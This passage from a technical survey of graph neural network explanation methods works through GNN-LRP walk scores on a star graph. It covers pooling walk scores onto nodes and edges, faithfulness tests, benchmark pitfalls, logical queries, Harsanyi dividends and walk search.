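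| Last node | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Any visit | 25 | 11 | 58 |
| Equal shares | 12 | 5⅓ | 28 |
| Highest walk | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Output lost if the user deletes the node | 25 | 11 | not additive |

$D$ still ranks first under most of the rules, but first-node pooling gives it only 36% of the total, while 89% of the output depends on it. The gap grows with the size of the star. With nine leaves, first-node pooling gives $D$ 21%, while deleting it removes 93% of the output. The extra leaves have their own features, so more walks start at leaves, but nearly all of those walks still pass through $D$.

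Any-visit pooling matches the effect of deletion exactly here, because the nodes do not divide their values and the remaining connections keep their strengths. On the original star, it gave each leaf 5/16, even though deleting all the leaves and rerunning the model changed nothing. A user can't tell from the walk scores alone whether any-visit pooling will match deletion. That depends on whether the prediction relies on the decisive node's features or on its connections, and on whether the model rescales connections when a node disappears.

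The all-ones case occurs in actual research, for example in the artificial graphs of Schnake and colleagues. Their network distinguished two kinds of randomly grown graph with over 95% accuracy, using only the connections. Its connection strengths were 1/2, which on the star would divide every walk's score by four and leave each node's share unchanged.

### Pooling onto edges

Many GNN explanation methods score edges, so researchers who compare methods often convert walk scores into edge scores. The conversion loses the order in which edges follow one another. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan et al., 2022) illustrates this with a traffic jam at a junction with two roads in and two roads out. Suppose all the cars from the first road in take the first road out, and all the cars from the second take the second. If the drivers swapped exits, all four roads would carry the same traffic as before. The edge scores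 would be the same in both cases, but someone planning an overpass needs to know which exit the cars from each road take.

Gui and colleagues' method, FlowX, scores the same objects as GNN-LRP but calls them message flows. Because a walk cannot be removed on its own, FlowX removes connections one at a time in random order, each in a single layer, and divides the change in the output equally among the walks that each removal breaks. A later training step adjusts the scores. On the star, cutting the connection from $D$ to $a$ in the first layer removes both $Daa$ and $DaD$. If the other strengths stay fixed, the output falls by 1/4, which is the sum of their scores. This kind of experiment can confirm the sum, but not how to divide it between the two walks.

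Edge scores do not necessarily identify a decisive node better than node scores do. The star has ten directed connections, counting each edge once in each direction and each self-loop once. Only the self-loop of $D$ belongs to $D$ alone. If an edge's score is the sum of the walks that cross it, this self-loop gets 1/4, with 1/16 from $DDD$ and 3/16 from $DDa$, $DDb$ and $DDc$ together. That is less than the 5/16 for the connection from $D$ to $a$.

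For methods that score nodes, Gui and colleagues instead give each edge the average score of the two nodes it joins. This reverses the ranking. Node-level LRP gives $D$ a score of 1 and the leaves 0, so the self-loop of $D$ gets 1 and each edge between $D$ and a leaf gets 1/2.

| Connection | Walks summed, each counted once | Walks summed, counted at every crossing | Average of node-level LRP scores |
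|---|---|---|---|
| D to itself | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1 |
| D to a leaf | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| A leaf to D | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| A leaf to itself | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Gui and colleagues point out that their metrics depend only on the ranking of edges, not on the size of the scores. But the conversions change the ranking, so they can account for part of the difference between a walk-based and a node-based method.

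Edge pooling works well for questions about edges. Schnake and colleagues averaged the contributions of chemical bonds over 1,000 molecules, using a network that predicts a molecule's energy. They defined energy so that it is high for molecules that are hard to break. Contributions rose from single to double to triple bonds, as chemists would expect, although the network never received bond types as input.

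### What the DIG library does

Many users will encounter GNN-LRP through DIG, an open-source library for deep learning on graphs. Its GNN-LRP code lists every walk, including those that use self-loops, scores each one, and passes the scores to `explain_edges_with_loop`. DIG's code for GNN-GI and FlowX calls the same function. Gui and colleagues, who used DIG's implementations in their experiments, write that all three methods score an edge by summing the contributions of all walks that go through it, which is any-visit pooling applied to edges.

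They don't specify whether a walk that crosses the same connection twice counts once or twice. When DIG trains FlowX, it sums the walk scores for each connection in each layer and then sums over the layers, so $DDD$ counts twice for the self-loop of $D$. On the star, this raises the self-loop from just below the connections that leave $D$ to a tie with them, so it doesn't outrank them under either count.

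DIG's next step can turn such a small difference into a large one. It converts the edge scores into a yes-or-no selection with a default sparsity of 0.7, which keeps about the top 30% of connections, or three out of ten for the star. If each walk counts once, these three are the connections from $D$ to $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the self-loop of $D$ is not selected. The selected edges then touch all four nodes, and $D$ differs from the others only in that all three edges meet there.

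In DIG's code, the effect of $\gamma$ on spreading also depends on the model being explained. For GCNs, the code enlarges only the positive weights, as the LRP rule requires. For graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which use a small multi-layer network in the combine step, it multiplies positive and negative weights by the same factor. Apart from the influence of biases, this factor cancels in the LRP fraction, so changing $\gamma$ in those layers has little effect.

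### Drawing all the walks at once

Users also pool walk scores when they look at a picture of the walks instead of calculating node scores. Schnake and colleagues draw walks as lines on top of the graph, red for positive scores and blue for negative, with circles where a walk stays at a node. In their drawings of molecules, stronger walks are more opaque. The colours build up where many walks overlap, so the viewer adds the walks together by eye, much as any-visit pooling does.

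Suppose each crossing on the star adds ink in proportion to the walk's score. The line between $D$ and $a$ gets 1/16 from $DDa$, 1/8 from $Daa$, and 1/8 twice from $DaD$, which goes out and back. Its total is 7/16, while the circle at $D$ gets 5/16 and the circle at each leaf gets 1/8. The three lines to the leaves are therefore the darkest marks in the picture, although no leaf supplied any signal.

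Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that a single drawing can't always show the finer details, and for the molecule paracetamol they use separate drawings for walks that cover different numbers of edges. The network predicted the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed over a molecule. Walks that stayed at one atom reflected the type of atom, especially how strongly it attracts electrons. Walks over one edge marked the positive and negative ends of the molecule, while walks over three edges appeared to dampen that pattern. A single drawing would show these effects on top of one another.

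Separating the walks this way also helps on the star. The drawing for walks that cover no edges contains only $DDD$, so it marks only $D$. The mark is faint because $DDD$ has 1/16 of the relevance, and the other 15/16 is in the drawing for walks over one edge. Subgraph relevance and logical queries extend this sorting by comparing chosen groups of walks.

To make the longer walks in the paracetamol drawings visible, Schnake and colleagues raised the scores of walks over two and three edges to the power 0.7. This leaves a score of 1 unchanged but raises a score of 0.01 to about 0.04, so the weakest of these walks look stronger relative to the strongest than they really are.

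## When a highlighted neighbour is a mistake and when it is not

A drawing of the star can put its darkest lines on leaves that supplied no signal. Whether that is an error depends on what a reader means by calling a leaf irrelevant. The word has three common meanings:

- The leaf's own features carry no evidence for the prediction.
- Removing the leaf would not change the output.
- The leaf plays no part in the real-world cause of whatever the model predicts.

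A node can be irrelevant in one of these senses and relevant in another, so each sense needs its own test.

### Three tests on the star

In the dividing version of the star, each node splits its value among itself and its neighbours. In an adding version, each node sends its full value to itself and to each neighbour. $D$ again has the feature 1 and the leaves have 0. After one layer, all four nodes hold 1. After two layers, $D$ holds 1 + 3 = 4 and each leaf holds 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. Ten walks start at $D$, and each has a score of 1.

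With their current features, the leaves carry no evidence in either version, because no walk that starts at a leaf has any relevance. But if $a$ had the feature 1 instead of 0, the output would rise from 1 to 2 in the dividing version and from 10 to 16 in the adding version. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, repeats a warning from Bilodeau and colleagues that a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output if it changes.

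The two versions differ when a user deletes leaves and reruns the model. The leaf scores below come from any-visit pooling, which adds up the scores of all walks that contain the leaf.

| Leaves left | Dividing: output | Dividing: score of each leaf | Adding: output | Adding: score of each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5/16 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/9 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |

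In the adding version, deleting a leaf lowers the output by exactly 3, which is the leaf's score. The leaves carry no evidence, yet 90% of the output depends on them. In the dividing version, deleting a leaf does not change the output, but it raises the scores of the remaining leaves.

Yet the two explanations of the full star look almost the same. A leaf's score is 31% of the output in the dividing version and 30% in the adding version. A reader who sees only these percentages can't tell that deleting the leaf would change nothing in the dividing version but remove 30% of the output in the adding version.

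The star alone can't show whether a leaf is relevant in the real-world sense, because that depends on what the nodes stand for. Suppose $D$ is a person with an infection and the leaves are healthy contacts. If the adding network predicts how far the infection will spread, the contacts are part of the cause, since each can catch it and pass it on. If the same network predicts how ill $D$ will become, they probably aren't. The walk scores and the effects of deletion are identical in both cases. But a model of $D$'s illness that depends on the number of contacts has learned something wrong, and an explanation that left out the leaves would hide the flaw.

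### Walk scores as a record of the route

Defenders of walk scores can argue that the scores are correct and that the mistake lies in reading a route as a list of causes. A walk score measures how much of the output travelled along one route, and a node that relayed the signal was on that route. Similarly, a parcel's tracking record lists every depot it passed through, including depots that another could easily have replaced, without implying that any of them sent the parcel.

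The method's developers often describe it this way. Xiong and colleagues present relevant walks as a way to reveal important flows of information in the network. Schnake and colleagues wanted to distinguish a node's own role from its role together with its neighbours, which also fits this view. The score of $DaD$ applies to $D$ and $a$ jointly, so nothing about $a$ alone follows from it.

The adding star supports this defence. An explanation that marked only $D$ would identify the source of the signal, but $D$ alone produces an output of 1, not 10.

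*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for including neighbours. It calls an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters the output, and strictly faithful if it meets both conditions. For injective GNNs, which never give two different inputs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction about one node is everything within $T$ steps of that node, where $T$ is the number of layers. For a prediction about a whole graph, it is the whole graph.

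The adding star fits this pattern. Deleting any node changes the output, so no explanation smaller than the full star is strictly faithful. The dividing star isn't injective, since its output is 1 with or without the leaves. If we only allow deleting nodes, $D$ alone is a strictly faithful explanation of the dividing star's output.

However, the theorem gives the defence only limited support, because an explanation that always contains the whole neighbourhood would be the same whatever weights the network had learned. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that perfectly faithful explanations of these networks are uninformative, and that smaller explanations must lose some faithfulness.

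The comparison with a parcel also works best when the LRP rule divides relevance exactly as the network combined its values, as it does on the star. With a positive $\gamma$, a leaf's score can depend partly on the value of $\gamma$ the user chose, so it is less clearly a record of what the network did.

### How people use the scores

The main problem with the defence is that people use highlighted nodes to decide what a prediction depends on. Schnake and colleagues do so themselves when they test GNN-LRP. They add up the scores of the walks inside a subgraph and treat the difference between two such sums as the effect of adding or removing nodes.

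On the adding star, the scores of the walks that avoid $a$ add up to 7, which is the output without $a$. On the dividing star they add up to 11/16, but the output without $a$ is 1. It is reasonable to test walk scores by removing a node, because scores that couldn't predict the effect of any change would have little practical use. But someone who ranks nodes by their expected effect on the output can't then defend a wrong ranking by saying that the scores only describe routes.

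Conservation makes such mistakes hard to avoid. The scores must add up to the output, so the method has to assign a leaf a score even for value that would have reached the output without it.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a broader result, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* also quotes. If a feature-scoring method satisfies completeness and linearity, its users cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks such as finding features on which a model wrongly relies. Completeness is essentially the conservation rule. Linearity requires the scores for the sum of two models to equal the sum of their separate scores, which the $\gamma$ rule does not guarantee. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every use of GNN-LRP, but it shows that a correct total doesn't prevent this kind of misreading.

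So the defence holds for a list of walks that the user presents as routes, but it holds for a map of "important nodes" only if someone has checked that removing those nodes changes the output.

### Where removal is a poor guide

Removal is also an imperfect test of relevance. Suppose the adding network predicts "yes" whenever its output is above 5. Removing one leaf gives an output of 7, which is still a "yes", but removing two gives 4, which is a "no". A user who tests each leaf by removing it alone would find every leaf irrelevant, although a "yes" requires at least two of them.

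Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raise the same objection with motifs, which are small patterns of connected nodes. If either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the prediction. In a deletion test, that motif would then appear unimportant even though the model uses it. They also point out that deleting parts of a graph can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

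Whether the third leaf belongs in the explanation depends on what the user wants to know. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes the smallest subgraph that is enough for the predicted class from an explanation that contains all possible causes of the prediction. It proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph has no faithfulness. For the network with a threshold of 5, $D$ and any two leaves are enough, so there are three equally small explanations. Each omits a leaf that contributes exactly as much as either of the two it includes.

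### What a planted answer can settle

To build a benchmark with a known answer, researchers generate a random graph, attach a motif such as a five-node "house", and let the motif determine the label. They then count every highlighted node outside the motif as an error. This is fair only if the trained model uses the whole motif and nothing else.

Faber and colleagues recommend artificial benchmarks, but only if the designers rule out several ways in which the planted answer can be wrong:

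- A model may recognise one class and give the other as its default answer. It then never looks for the second class's motif.
- Part of a motif may be enough, so the model has no reason to use the rest.
- A trivial rule, such as highlighting the nearest neighbours, may happen to match the planted answer.
- The model may have learned the task badly, or its architecture may force it to process nodes outside the motif.

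The trivial rule matters most for credit spreading, because a benchmark may reward a method for spreading relevance to neighbours if the planted answer includes them. For example, one of the artificial tasks of Higgins and colleagues counts a hub's neighbours as correct, while another counts only a single node.

*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) found the first two problems in widely used benchmarks. It describes a GNN built from decision trees, so that a person can read every step of its computation. In one benchmark, BA-2Motifs, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a house or a cycle. The model checked for at least five nodes that belonged to a house and predicted "cycle" if it didn't find them. An explanation that didn't highlight the cycle would score lower, even though the model never checked for one.

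In another benchmark, Tree-Cycle, the task is to find the nodes of a cycle attached to a balanced binary tree. Apart from the root of the tree, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbours. The model therefore classified a node by checking whether its neighbours had two neighbours each. This took two layers, too few for any node to receive information from the whole cycle. Müller and colleagues conclude that the correct explanation for a node is the neighbours of its neighbours, without the rest of the cycle.

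This example also shows that knowing how a model reaches its prediction doesn't settle how to divide importance among the nodes. The model responds to a neighbour having two connections. One could assign the importance to the neighbour itself or, as Müller and colleagues do, to the nodes at the other ends of its connections. A walk from those nodes to the classified node passes through the neighbour, so a walk-based explanation would include them all.

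The problem also affects real data. Several papers treat a nitro group as the correct explanation in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations. Müller and colleagues report that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so its presence can't separate the two classes. They also found a simple rule based on counting connections that was 89% accurate. Some of the confusion comes from papers that use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, but call it MUTAG. These findings show that shortcuts exist, but an ordinary GNN trained on the same data might learn something else.

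An explanation can also match the planted answer when it shouldn't. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) attached motifs to larger base graphs and linked the type of motif to the type of base graph, to train a deliberately biased model. A good explanation should have exposed the bias, but PGExplainer, a method that learns to select important edges, still highlighted mostly the motif. A benchmark that compared its output with the motif would have given it a high score even though it did not reveal the bias.

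*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this objection. It studies GNNs in which one part selects a subgraph as the explanation and another part predicts the label from it. In one task, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selecting part can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then pass on only the violet node for one answer or only the green node for the other. The predictions are then perfect, but the explanation consists of a node that is present in every graph.

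They also trained models whose explanations were very close to what people expected, although the models also relied on other information. Some models learned misleading explanations without any such manipulation. The explanations for one model, which recognised handwritten digits with about 87% accuracy, highlighted background pixels.

GNN-LRP calculates its scores from a finished model, so it has no trained selector that could learn a code like this. But matching a benchmark's expected answer is still not evidence that an explanation reflects what the model used.

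### Testing for superfluous neighbours

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches the expected answer and faithful if it matches what the model did. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) considers faithfulness much harder to establish, because real data rarely has a known correct explanation. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by building models whose output is an exact sum of terms, and these terms are the reported contributions. It measures plausibility separately.

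For other GNNs, most faithfulness tests change the graph and check how the output changes. Many are poor at detecting a neighbour that shouldn't be in the explanation. Suppose an explanation of the dividing star contains $D$ and $a$. If a user keeps these two nodes and deletes the rest, the output is still 1, so the explanation passes. If the user deletes only $D$ and $a$, the output falls to 0, so it passes again. An explanation that contained only $D$ would get the same results.

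Azzolin and colleagues (2025) proved that this is a general weakness of common tests that delete the explanation, or a random fraction of its edges. The results don't depend on how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. An explanation with many irrelevant edges then scores worse, because more of the deletions have no effect. When they enlarged explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on an existing test rose from 18 to 21, where higher is better, while the score on their own test fell from 54 to 34.

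Azzolin and colleagues (2026) introduce another test, which leaves the explanation intact and tries many different deletions from the rest of the graph. On the task with coloured nodes, it rejected 48–49% of the misleading explanations, while one older test rejected at most 3%. But they acknowledge that it can't detect when an explanation contains everything relevant plus some irrelevant parts. Credit spreading produces this kind of error on the dividing star.

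*GInX-Eval* addresses the problem of strange inputs by retraining the model after removing edges, then measures how informative those edges were. This can show whether a planted answer is useful to a GNN at all. But a retrained model may learn to use other information, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence of what the original model relied on.

The idea of deleting a fixed number of parts can be tested on the star, using nodes instead of edges. If the explanation of the dividing star contains only $D$, deleting that node lowers the output by 1. If it contains $D$ and $a$, deleting one of them at random lowers the output by 1/2 on average, so the superfluous leaf counts against the explanation. On the adding star, however, including $a$ also reduces the average loss, from 10 to 6.5, although the output depends on $a$. The average falls whether the added neighbour matters less than $D$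 or doesn't matter at all. To tell these cases apart, the user has to delete $a$ by itself and run the model again.

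## Comparing walks to isolate the decisive node

Deleting nodes to test their importance takes a separate run of the model for every deletion. Comparing walk scores takes less computation, because a user can pick two groups of walks, add up the scores in each and subtract one total from the other without running the model on a changed graph.

Most of these comparisons use subgraph relevance, the summed relevance of all walks that never leave a chosen set of nodes $S$:

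$$R_S = \sum_{W \subseteq S} R_W$$

Here $W \subseteq S$ means that every node on the walk $W$ is in $S$. The table compares this sum with the output of the dividing star when the user keeps only the nodes in $S$ and runs the model again.

| Nodes in S | Subgraph relevance | Output of a new run |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1/16 | 1 |
| D, a | 6/16 | 1 |
| D, a, b | 11/16 | 1 |
| D, a, b, c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 |

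In the adding star, where each node sends its full value to itself and every neighbour, both columns would contain 1, 4, 7, 10 and 0. In the dividing star, the columns match only for the whole graph and for the leaves without $D$.

### Staying on the node or avoiding it

The simplest comparison uses only walks that never leave a node, so the score of node $v$ is $R_{\{v\}}$. This gives $D$ a score of 1/16, although $D$ alone yields the full output.

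It also favours poorly connected nodes. Suppose all four nodes of the dividing star have the feature 1. The walk $aaa$ then scores 1/4, because a leaf keeps half its value in each layer, while $DDD$ still scores 1/16. Every leaf would rank above $D$, although deleting any single node would lower the output by the same amount, from 4 to 3.

A user can instead start from the whole graph $G$ and subtract the walks that avoid the node:

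$$R_G - R_{G \setminus v}$$

With the original features, $D$ gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each leaf gets 1 − 11/16 = 5/16. These are the any-visit scores, which are right for $D$ but too high for the leaves. The gap between $D$ and its neighbours can shrink with fewer leaves and more layers. For example, if $D$ has one leaf and the network has three layers, the leaf gets 7/8 and $D$ gets 1.

### One node without another

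A leaf may score 5/16 because it contributes something itself or because it only relays a signal from $D$. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) introduced logical queries that can separate the two cases. A query combines conditions such as "visits $a$" and "avoids $D$", and its relevance is the sum of the scores of all walks that meet them. "And" and "not" are enough to express any logical relationship between nodes.

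One of their examples is the sentence "That was not bad", which a language model correctly judged to be positive. GNN-LRP also works for such models if words are treated as nodes. Ordinary LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The query for both words also had a high score, but the queries for one word without the other had low scores, so each word contributed little on its own.

On the star, the same queries sort all walks into four groups:

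| Walks | Formula | Dividing star | Adding star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit D, avoid a | $R_{G \setminus a} - R_{G \setminus \{a,D\}}$ | 11/16 | 7 |
| Visit a, avoid D | $R_{G \setminus D} - R_{G \setminus \{a,D\}}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Visit both | $R_G - R_{G \setminus a} - R_{G \setminus D} + R_{G \setminus \{a,D\}}$ | 5/16 | 3 |
| Avoid both | $R_{G \setminus \{a,D\}}$ | 0 | 0 |

The formula for "visit both" comes from the inclusion–exclusion rule. Let $A(S)$ be the relevance of all walks that visit at least one node in $S$. Adding $A(a)$ and $A(D)$ counts walks through both nodes twice, and walks through only one of them once. Subtracting $A(\{a, D\})$ takes one count away from each, which leaves only the walks through both:

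$$A(a \wedge D) = A(a) + A(D) - A(\{a, D\}) = \tfrac{5}{16} + 1 - 1 = \tfrac{5}{16}$$

Replacing each $A(S)$ with $R_G - R_{G \setminus S}$ gives the formula in the table.

The score for "$a$ without $D$" is zero, so all of $a$'s 5/16 comes from walks that also include $D$, while $D$ has 11/16 from walks that avoid $a$. This is the clearest sign in the walk scores that $D$ is the decisive node of the pair. It doesn't show that $a$ is dispensable, because the adding star has the same zero, and deleting $a$ there lowers the output from 10 to 7.

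The score for "$D$ without $a$" is harder to interpret because it depends on which neighbours the user excludes. It is 11/16 without $a$, 6/16 without $a$ and $b$, and 1/16 without any leaf, which is also the score of $DDD$. The score for the neighbour without $D$ is therefore a better check of whether a highlighted neighbour is only a relay than the score for $D$ without the neighbour.

Users don't always know which nodes to exclude, so Schnake and colleagues also developed an automatic search. It looks for the query that is true for the sets of words with high relevance and false for the others. They tried it on 36 sentences from film reviews with the form "A but B", in which B carried the overall sentiment. The best query included words from B in 83.9% of cases and excluded words from A in 93.5%. They then gave the model only the B part of 410 such sentences, and its accuracy fell only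 from 84.63% to 84.39%. This second test is important because the queries alone could not have shown that the model doesn't need A.

### Harsanyi dividends and the Shapley value

A finer comparison groups walks by the exact set of nodes they visit. $DDa$, $Daa$ and $DaD$ belong together because each visits $D$ and $a$ and no other node. The total score of such a group is the Harsanyi dividend of its set. In game theory, this is what a group of players achieves together beyond what its smaller subgroups achieve. For a set $S$, it is

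$$\mu_S = \sum_{W:\, \mathrm{set}(W) = S} R_W = \sum_{U \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |U|} R_U$$

where $\mathrm{set}(W)$ is the set of nodes on the walk and $|S|$ is the number of nodes in $S$. For $D$ and $a$ together, the right-hand side is $R_{\{D,a\}} - R_{\{D\}} - R_{\{a\}}$, which is 6/16 − 1/16 − 0 = 5/16. This matches the sum of the three walks, 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/8.

The two sums agree for any set. A walk that visits every node in $S$ lies inside no subset of $S$ except $S$ itself, so it counts once. If a walk misses some node $x$ of $S$, the subsets that contain the walk come in pairs, one with $x$ and one without. The formula gives the two subsets opposite signs, so the walk's contributions cancel.

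The star's dividends are 1/16 for $D$ alone, 5/16 for $D$ with each leaf, and zero for every other set of nodes. Dividends always add up to the output because every walk has exactly one set of visited nodes.

To get the Shapley value of a node, one divides each dividend equally among the nodes in its set and adds up the node's shares:

$$\phi_v = \sum_{S \ni v} \frac{\mu_S}{|S|} = \sum_{W \ni v} \frac{R_W}{n_W}$$

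The expression on the right, where $n_W$ is again the number of distinct nodes on the walk, is equal-share pooling, so the Shapley value of subgraph relevance spreads credit in the same way. The spreading comes from the subgraph relevances, not the Shapley formula. If the user instead reruns the model on every set of nodes, $D$ has a dividend of 1 and all other sets have 0, so the Shapley value of $D$ is 1.

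Schnake and colleagues extend the idea to any list of queries that covers every set. They divide each dividend equally among the queries that are true for its set, so the scores of the queries always add up to the prediction. On the star, the user's choice of queries determines the result:

| Pair of queries | Score for D's query | Score for the leaves' query |
|---|---|---|
| "D" and "any leaf" | 17/32 | 15/32 |
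| "D" and "any leaf without D" | 1 | 0 |
| "D without any leaf" and "any leaf" | 1/16 | 15/16 |

All three pairs conserve relevance. They differ only in how they assign the walks that $D$ shares with the leaves, and the walk scores provide no basis for preferring one pair over another.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added node, so Schnake and colleagues calculate dividends only for sets of up to four features. For a graph of 20 nodes, this reduces the number of sets from more than a million to 6,195. The restriction loses nothing in a three-layer GNN, because each walk has four positions and can visit at most four nodes.

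### Many-body terms in molecules

Chemists have long divided energy in a similar way. In the many-body expansion, each atom has its own energy, and each pair has a correction equal to the energy of the pair minus the energies of its two atoms. Larger groups have further corrections. Schnake and colleagues point out that these corrections are Harsanyi dividends if the model predicts energy.

In their 2022 work on subgraphs, Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to whole elements instead of single atoms. To find the joint relevance of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in a mutagenic molecule, they took the total for walks that use only these elements, subtracted the total for each pair of elements, and added back the total for each element, which the subtraction had removed twice. Carbon and nitrogen had strong joint relevance, as did nitrogen and oxygen.

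Bonneau and colleagues grouped the walks in their models of liquids into terms for two, three or more beads. The three-bead terms were close to zero for methane, but the networks needed them to reproduce the arrangement of water molecules. A separate model supports this result. It used only forces between pairs of beads, without neural networks, and reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles between water molecules.

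Grouping can also show that a pair matters more than either of its atoms. Schnake and colleagues studied a reaction in which a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another within a molecule. Unlike the scores of the single oxygen atoms, the scores for "oxygen and hydrogen" closely followed the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard estimate of the interaction energy of two atoms at a given distance.

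A user who wants the strength of a pair has to decide whether to count walks that also visit other atoms. Esders and colleagues define an inclusive measure, which counts them, and an exclusive measure, which does not. In the adding star with all features equal to 1, every walk has the same score, so we can compare the measures by counting walks:

| Pair | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| D and a | 10/28 | 6/28 |
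| a and b | 2/28 | 0 |

No edge connects the leaves $a$ and $b$. Their inclusive strength comes entirely from the walks $aDb$ and $bDa$, so it reflects their common neighbour. The exclusive measure avoids this but also removes four of the ten walks through $D$ and $a$. Esders and colleagues chose the inclusive measure because they considered the surroundings of a pair important.

They also argue against measuring a pair's interaction by moving one of its atoms, since this changes the atom's distance to every other atom too. But comparing walks describes the model, not necessarily the molecule. In models that predict energy, for example, pairs of nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions of any close pairs in SchNet but the weakest in PaiNN, another molecular GNN.

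### Adding up walks without listing them

All of these sums initially took a lot of computation because the original method scored each walk separately. Xiong and colleagues solved this in 2022 with a sum-product algorithm, which uses the fact that $xy + xz = x(y + z)$. When two walks share their steps near the input, the algorithm adds their relevance first and passes the total through those steps once.

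In each backward step, the algorithm collects relevance from the nodes in $S$ and ignores the rest:

$$r^{(l)}_J = \sum_{K \in S} T^{(l)}_{JK}\, r^{(l+1)}_K$$

Here $r^{(l+1)}_K$ lists the relevance that has reached each neuron of node $K$ through nodes in $S$, and $T^{(l)}_{JK}$ is the matrix of LRP fractions from the neurons of $K$ to those of $J$. After the last step, the relevance of the nodes in $S$ adds up to $R_S$.

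For $S = \{D, a\}$ on the dividing star, the calculation starts with the final relevances of 7/16 at $D$ and 3/16 at $a$. $D$ keeps 1/16 and passes 2/16 to $a$, and the algorithm drops the 4/16 that would go to $b$ and $c$. Leaf $a$ keeps 2/16 and passes 1/16 to $D$.

| Position in the walk | Relevance at D | Relevance at a |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 7/16 | 3/16 |
| Middle | 2/16 | 4/16 |
| First | 6/16 | 0 |

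The result is 6/16, as in the first table, but the calculation didn't use the scores of individual walks. For a subgraph of $n$ nodes and a network of $T$ layers, the work grows as $Tn^2$ instead of $n^T$. Xiong and colleagues timed both methods on subgraphs of five nodes. With three layers, listing the walks took 0.22 seconds and the new algorithm took 0.004 seconds. With seven layers, listing the walks took 142 seconds and the new algorithm took 0.01 seconds.

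Comparing walks then requires only a few backward passes. Subtracting the walks that avoid a node takes two, and the query "$a$ and $D$" takes four, one for each term in its formula.

The same paper introduces a compromise between walks that stay in a subgraph and walks that merely visit it. Xiong and colleagues expect two things of an important subgraph: the model should make almost the same prediction from it alone, and a very different prediction without it. Subgraph relevance considers only the first of these, because it ignores every walk that leaves the subgraph even once. Their variant counts all walks that visit $S$, but multiplies a walk's score by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each position outside $S$:

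$$R^{\alpha}_S = \sum_{W \text{ visits } S} \alpha^{k_W} R_W$$

where $k_W$ is the number of positions outside $S$. On the star, $D$ gets $(1 + 9\alpha + 6\alpha^2)/16$ and each leaf gets $(2\alpha + 3\alpha^2)/16$.

| α | D | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

With $\alpha = 0$ the score is subgraph relevance, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is what remains after subtracting the walks that avoid the node. A lower $\alpha$ separates $D$ more clearly from the leaves in relative terms but understates what $D$ contributes. Xiong and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ depends on the task and left the question of how to choose it to future work.

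### Searching for the strongest walks

Sometimes the user wants to see the walks themselves. *Relevant Walk Search* (Xiong et al.) replaces the sums in the algorithm with maxima, so that each neuron records only its best continuation. The Viterbi algorithm uses the same method to find the most probable sequence of hidden states in problems such as speech recognition.

The method works only with non-negative factors, since two negative factors can turn a poor partial route into a strong one. The search therefore ranks routes by absolute relevance and afterwards discards those with negative scores. To find the second-best route, it groups the remaining routes by the layer in which they first differ from the best one, searches each group and takes the strongest route found. It repeats this until it has found the $K$ strongest.

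This exact search finds routes through individual neurons, but a walk's score is a sum over many such routes. To find walks, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that chooses each node after adding up the relevance of its neurons. This works if a node's neurons pass on their relevance in similar proportions. On four datasets, the average cosine similarity of these proportions to their mean was above 0.8. The approximation found most of the strongest walks when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but it was much less accurate with $\gamma = 0$, and nobody has proved how large its errors can be.

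For a four-layer network and a graph of 1,000 people, used to trace infection chains, the search found 25 walks in 1.2 seconds. The estimated time to score every walk was more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or about 3,000 years.

Looking for what the strong walks have in common can help a user find a decisive node. The six strongest walks on the dividing star are $Daa$, $DaD$ and their counterparts for $b$ and $c$. $D$ is on all six, while each leaf is on only two. Marking every node on the list the same way would hide this difference.

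The list may also account for little of the prediction. For a dividing star with nine leaves and a three-layer network, the 18 strongest walks each score 0.025, so a list of ten holds only 25% of the relevance. Each leaf is on two of the 18 walks, so the list could include anywhere from five to all nine leaves, depending on how the program breaks ties, and any leaves it omits are just as relevant as those it includes.

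### Marginal and conditional relevance

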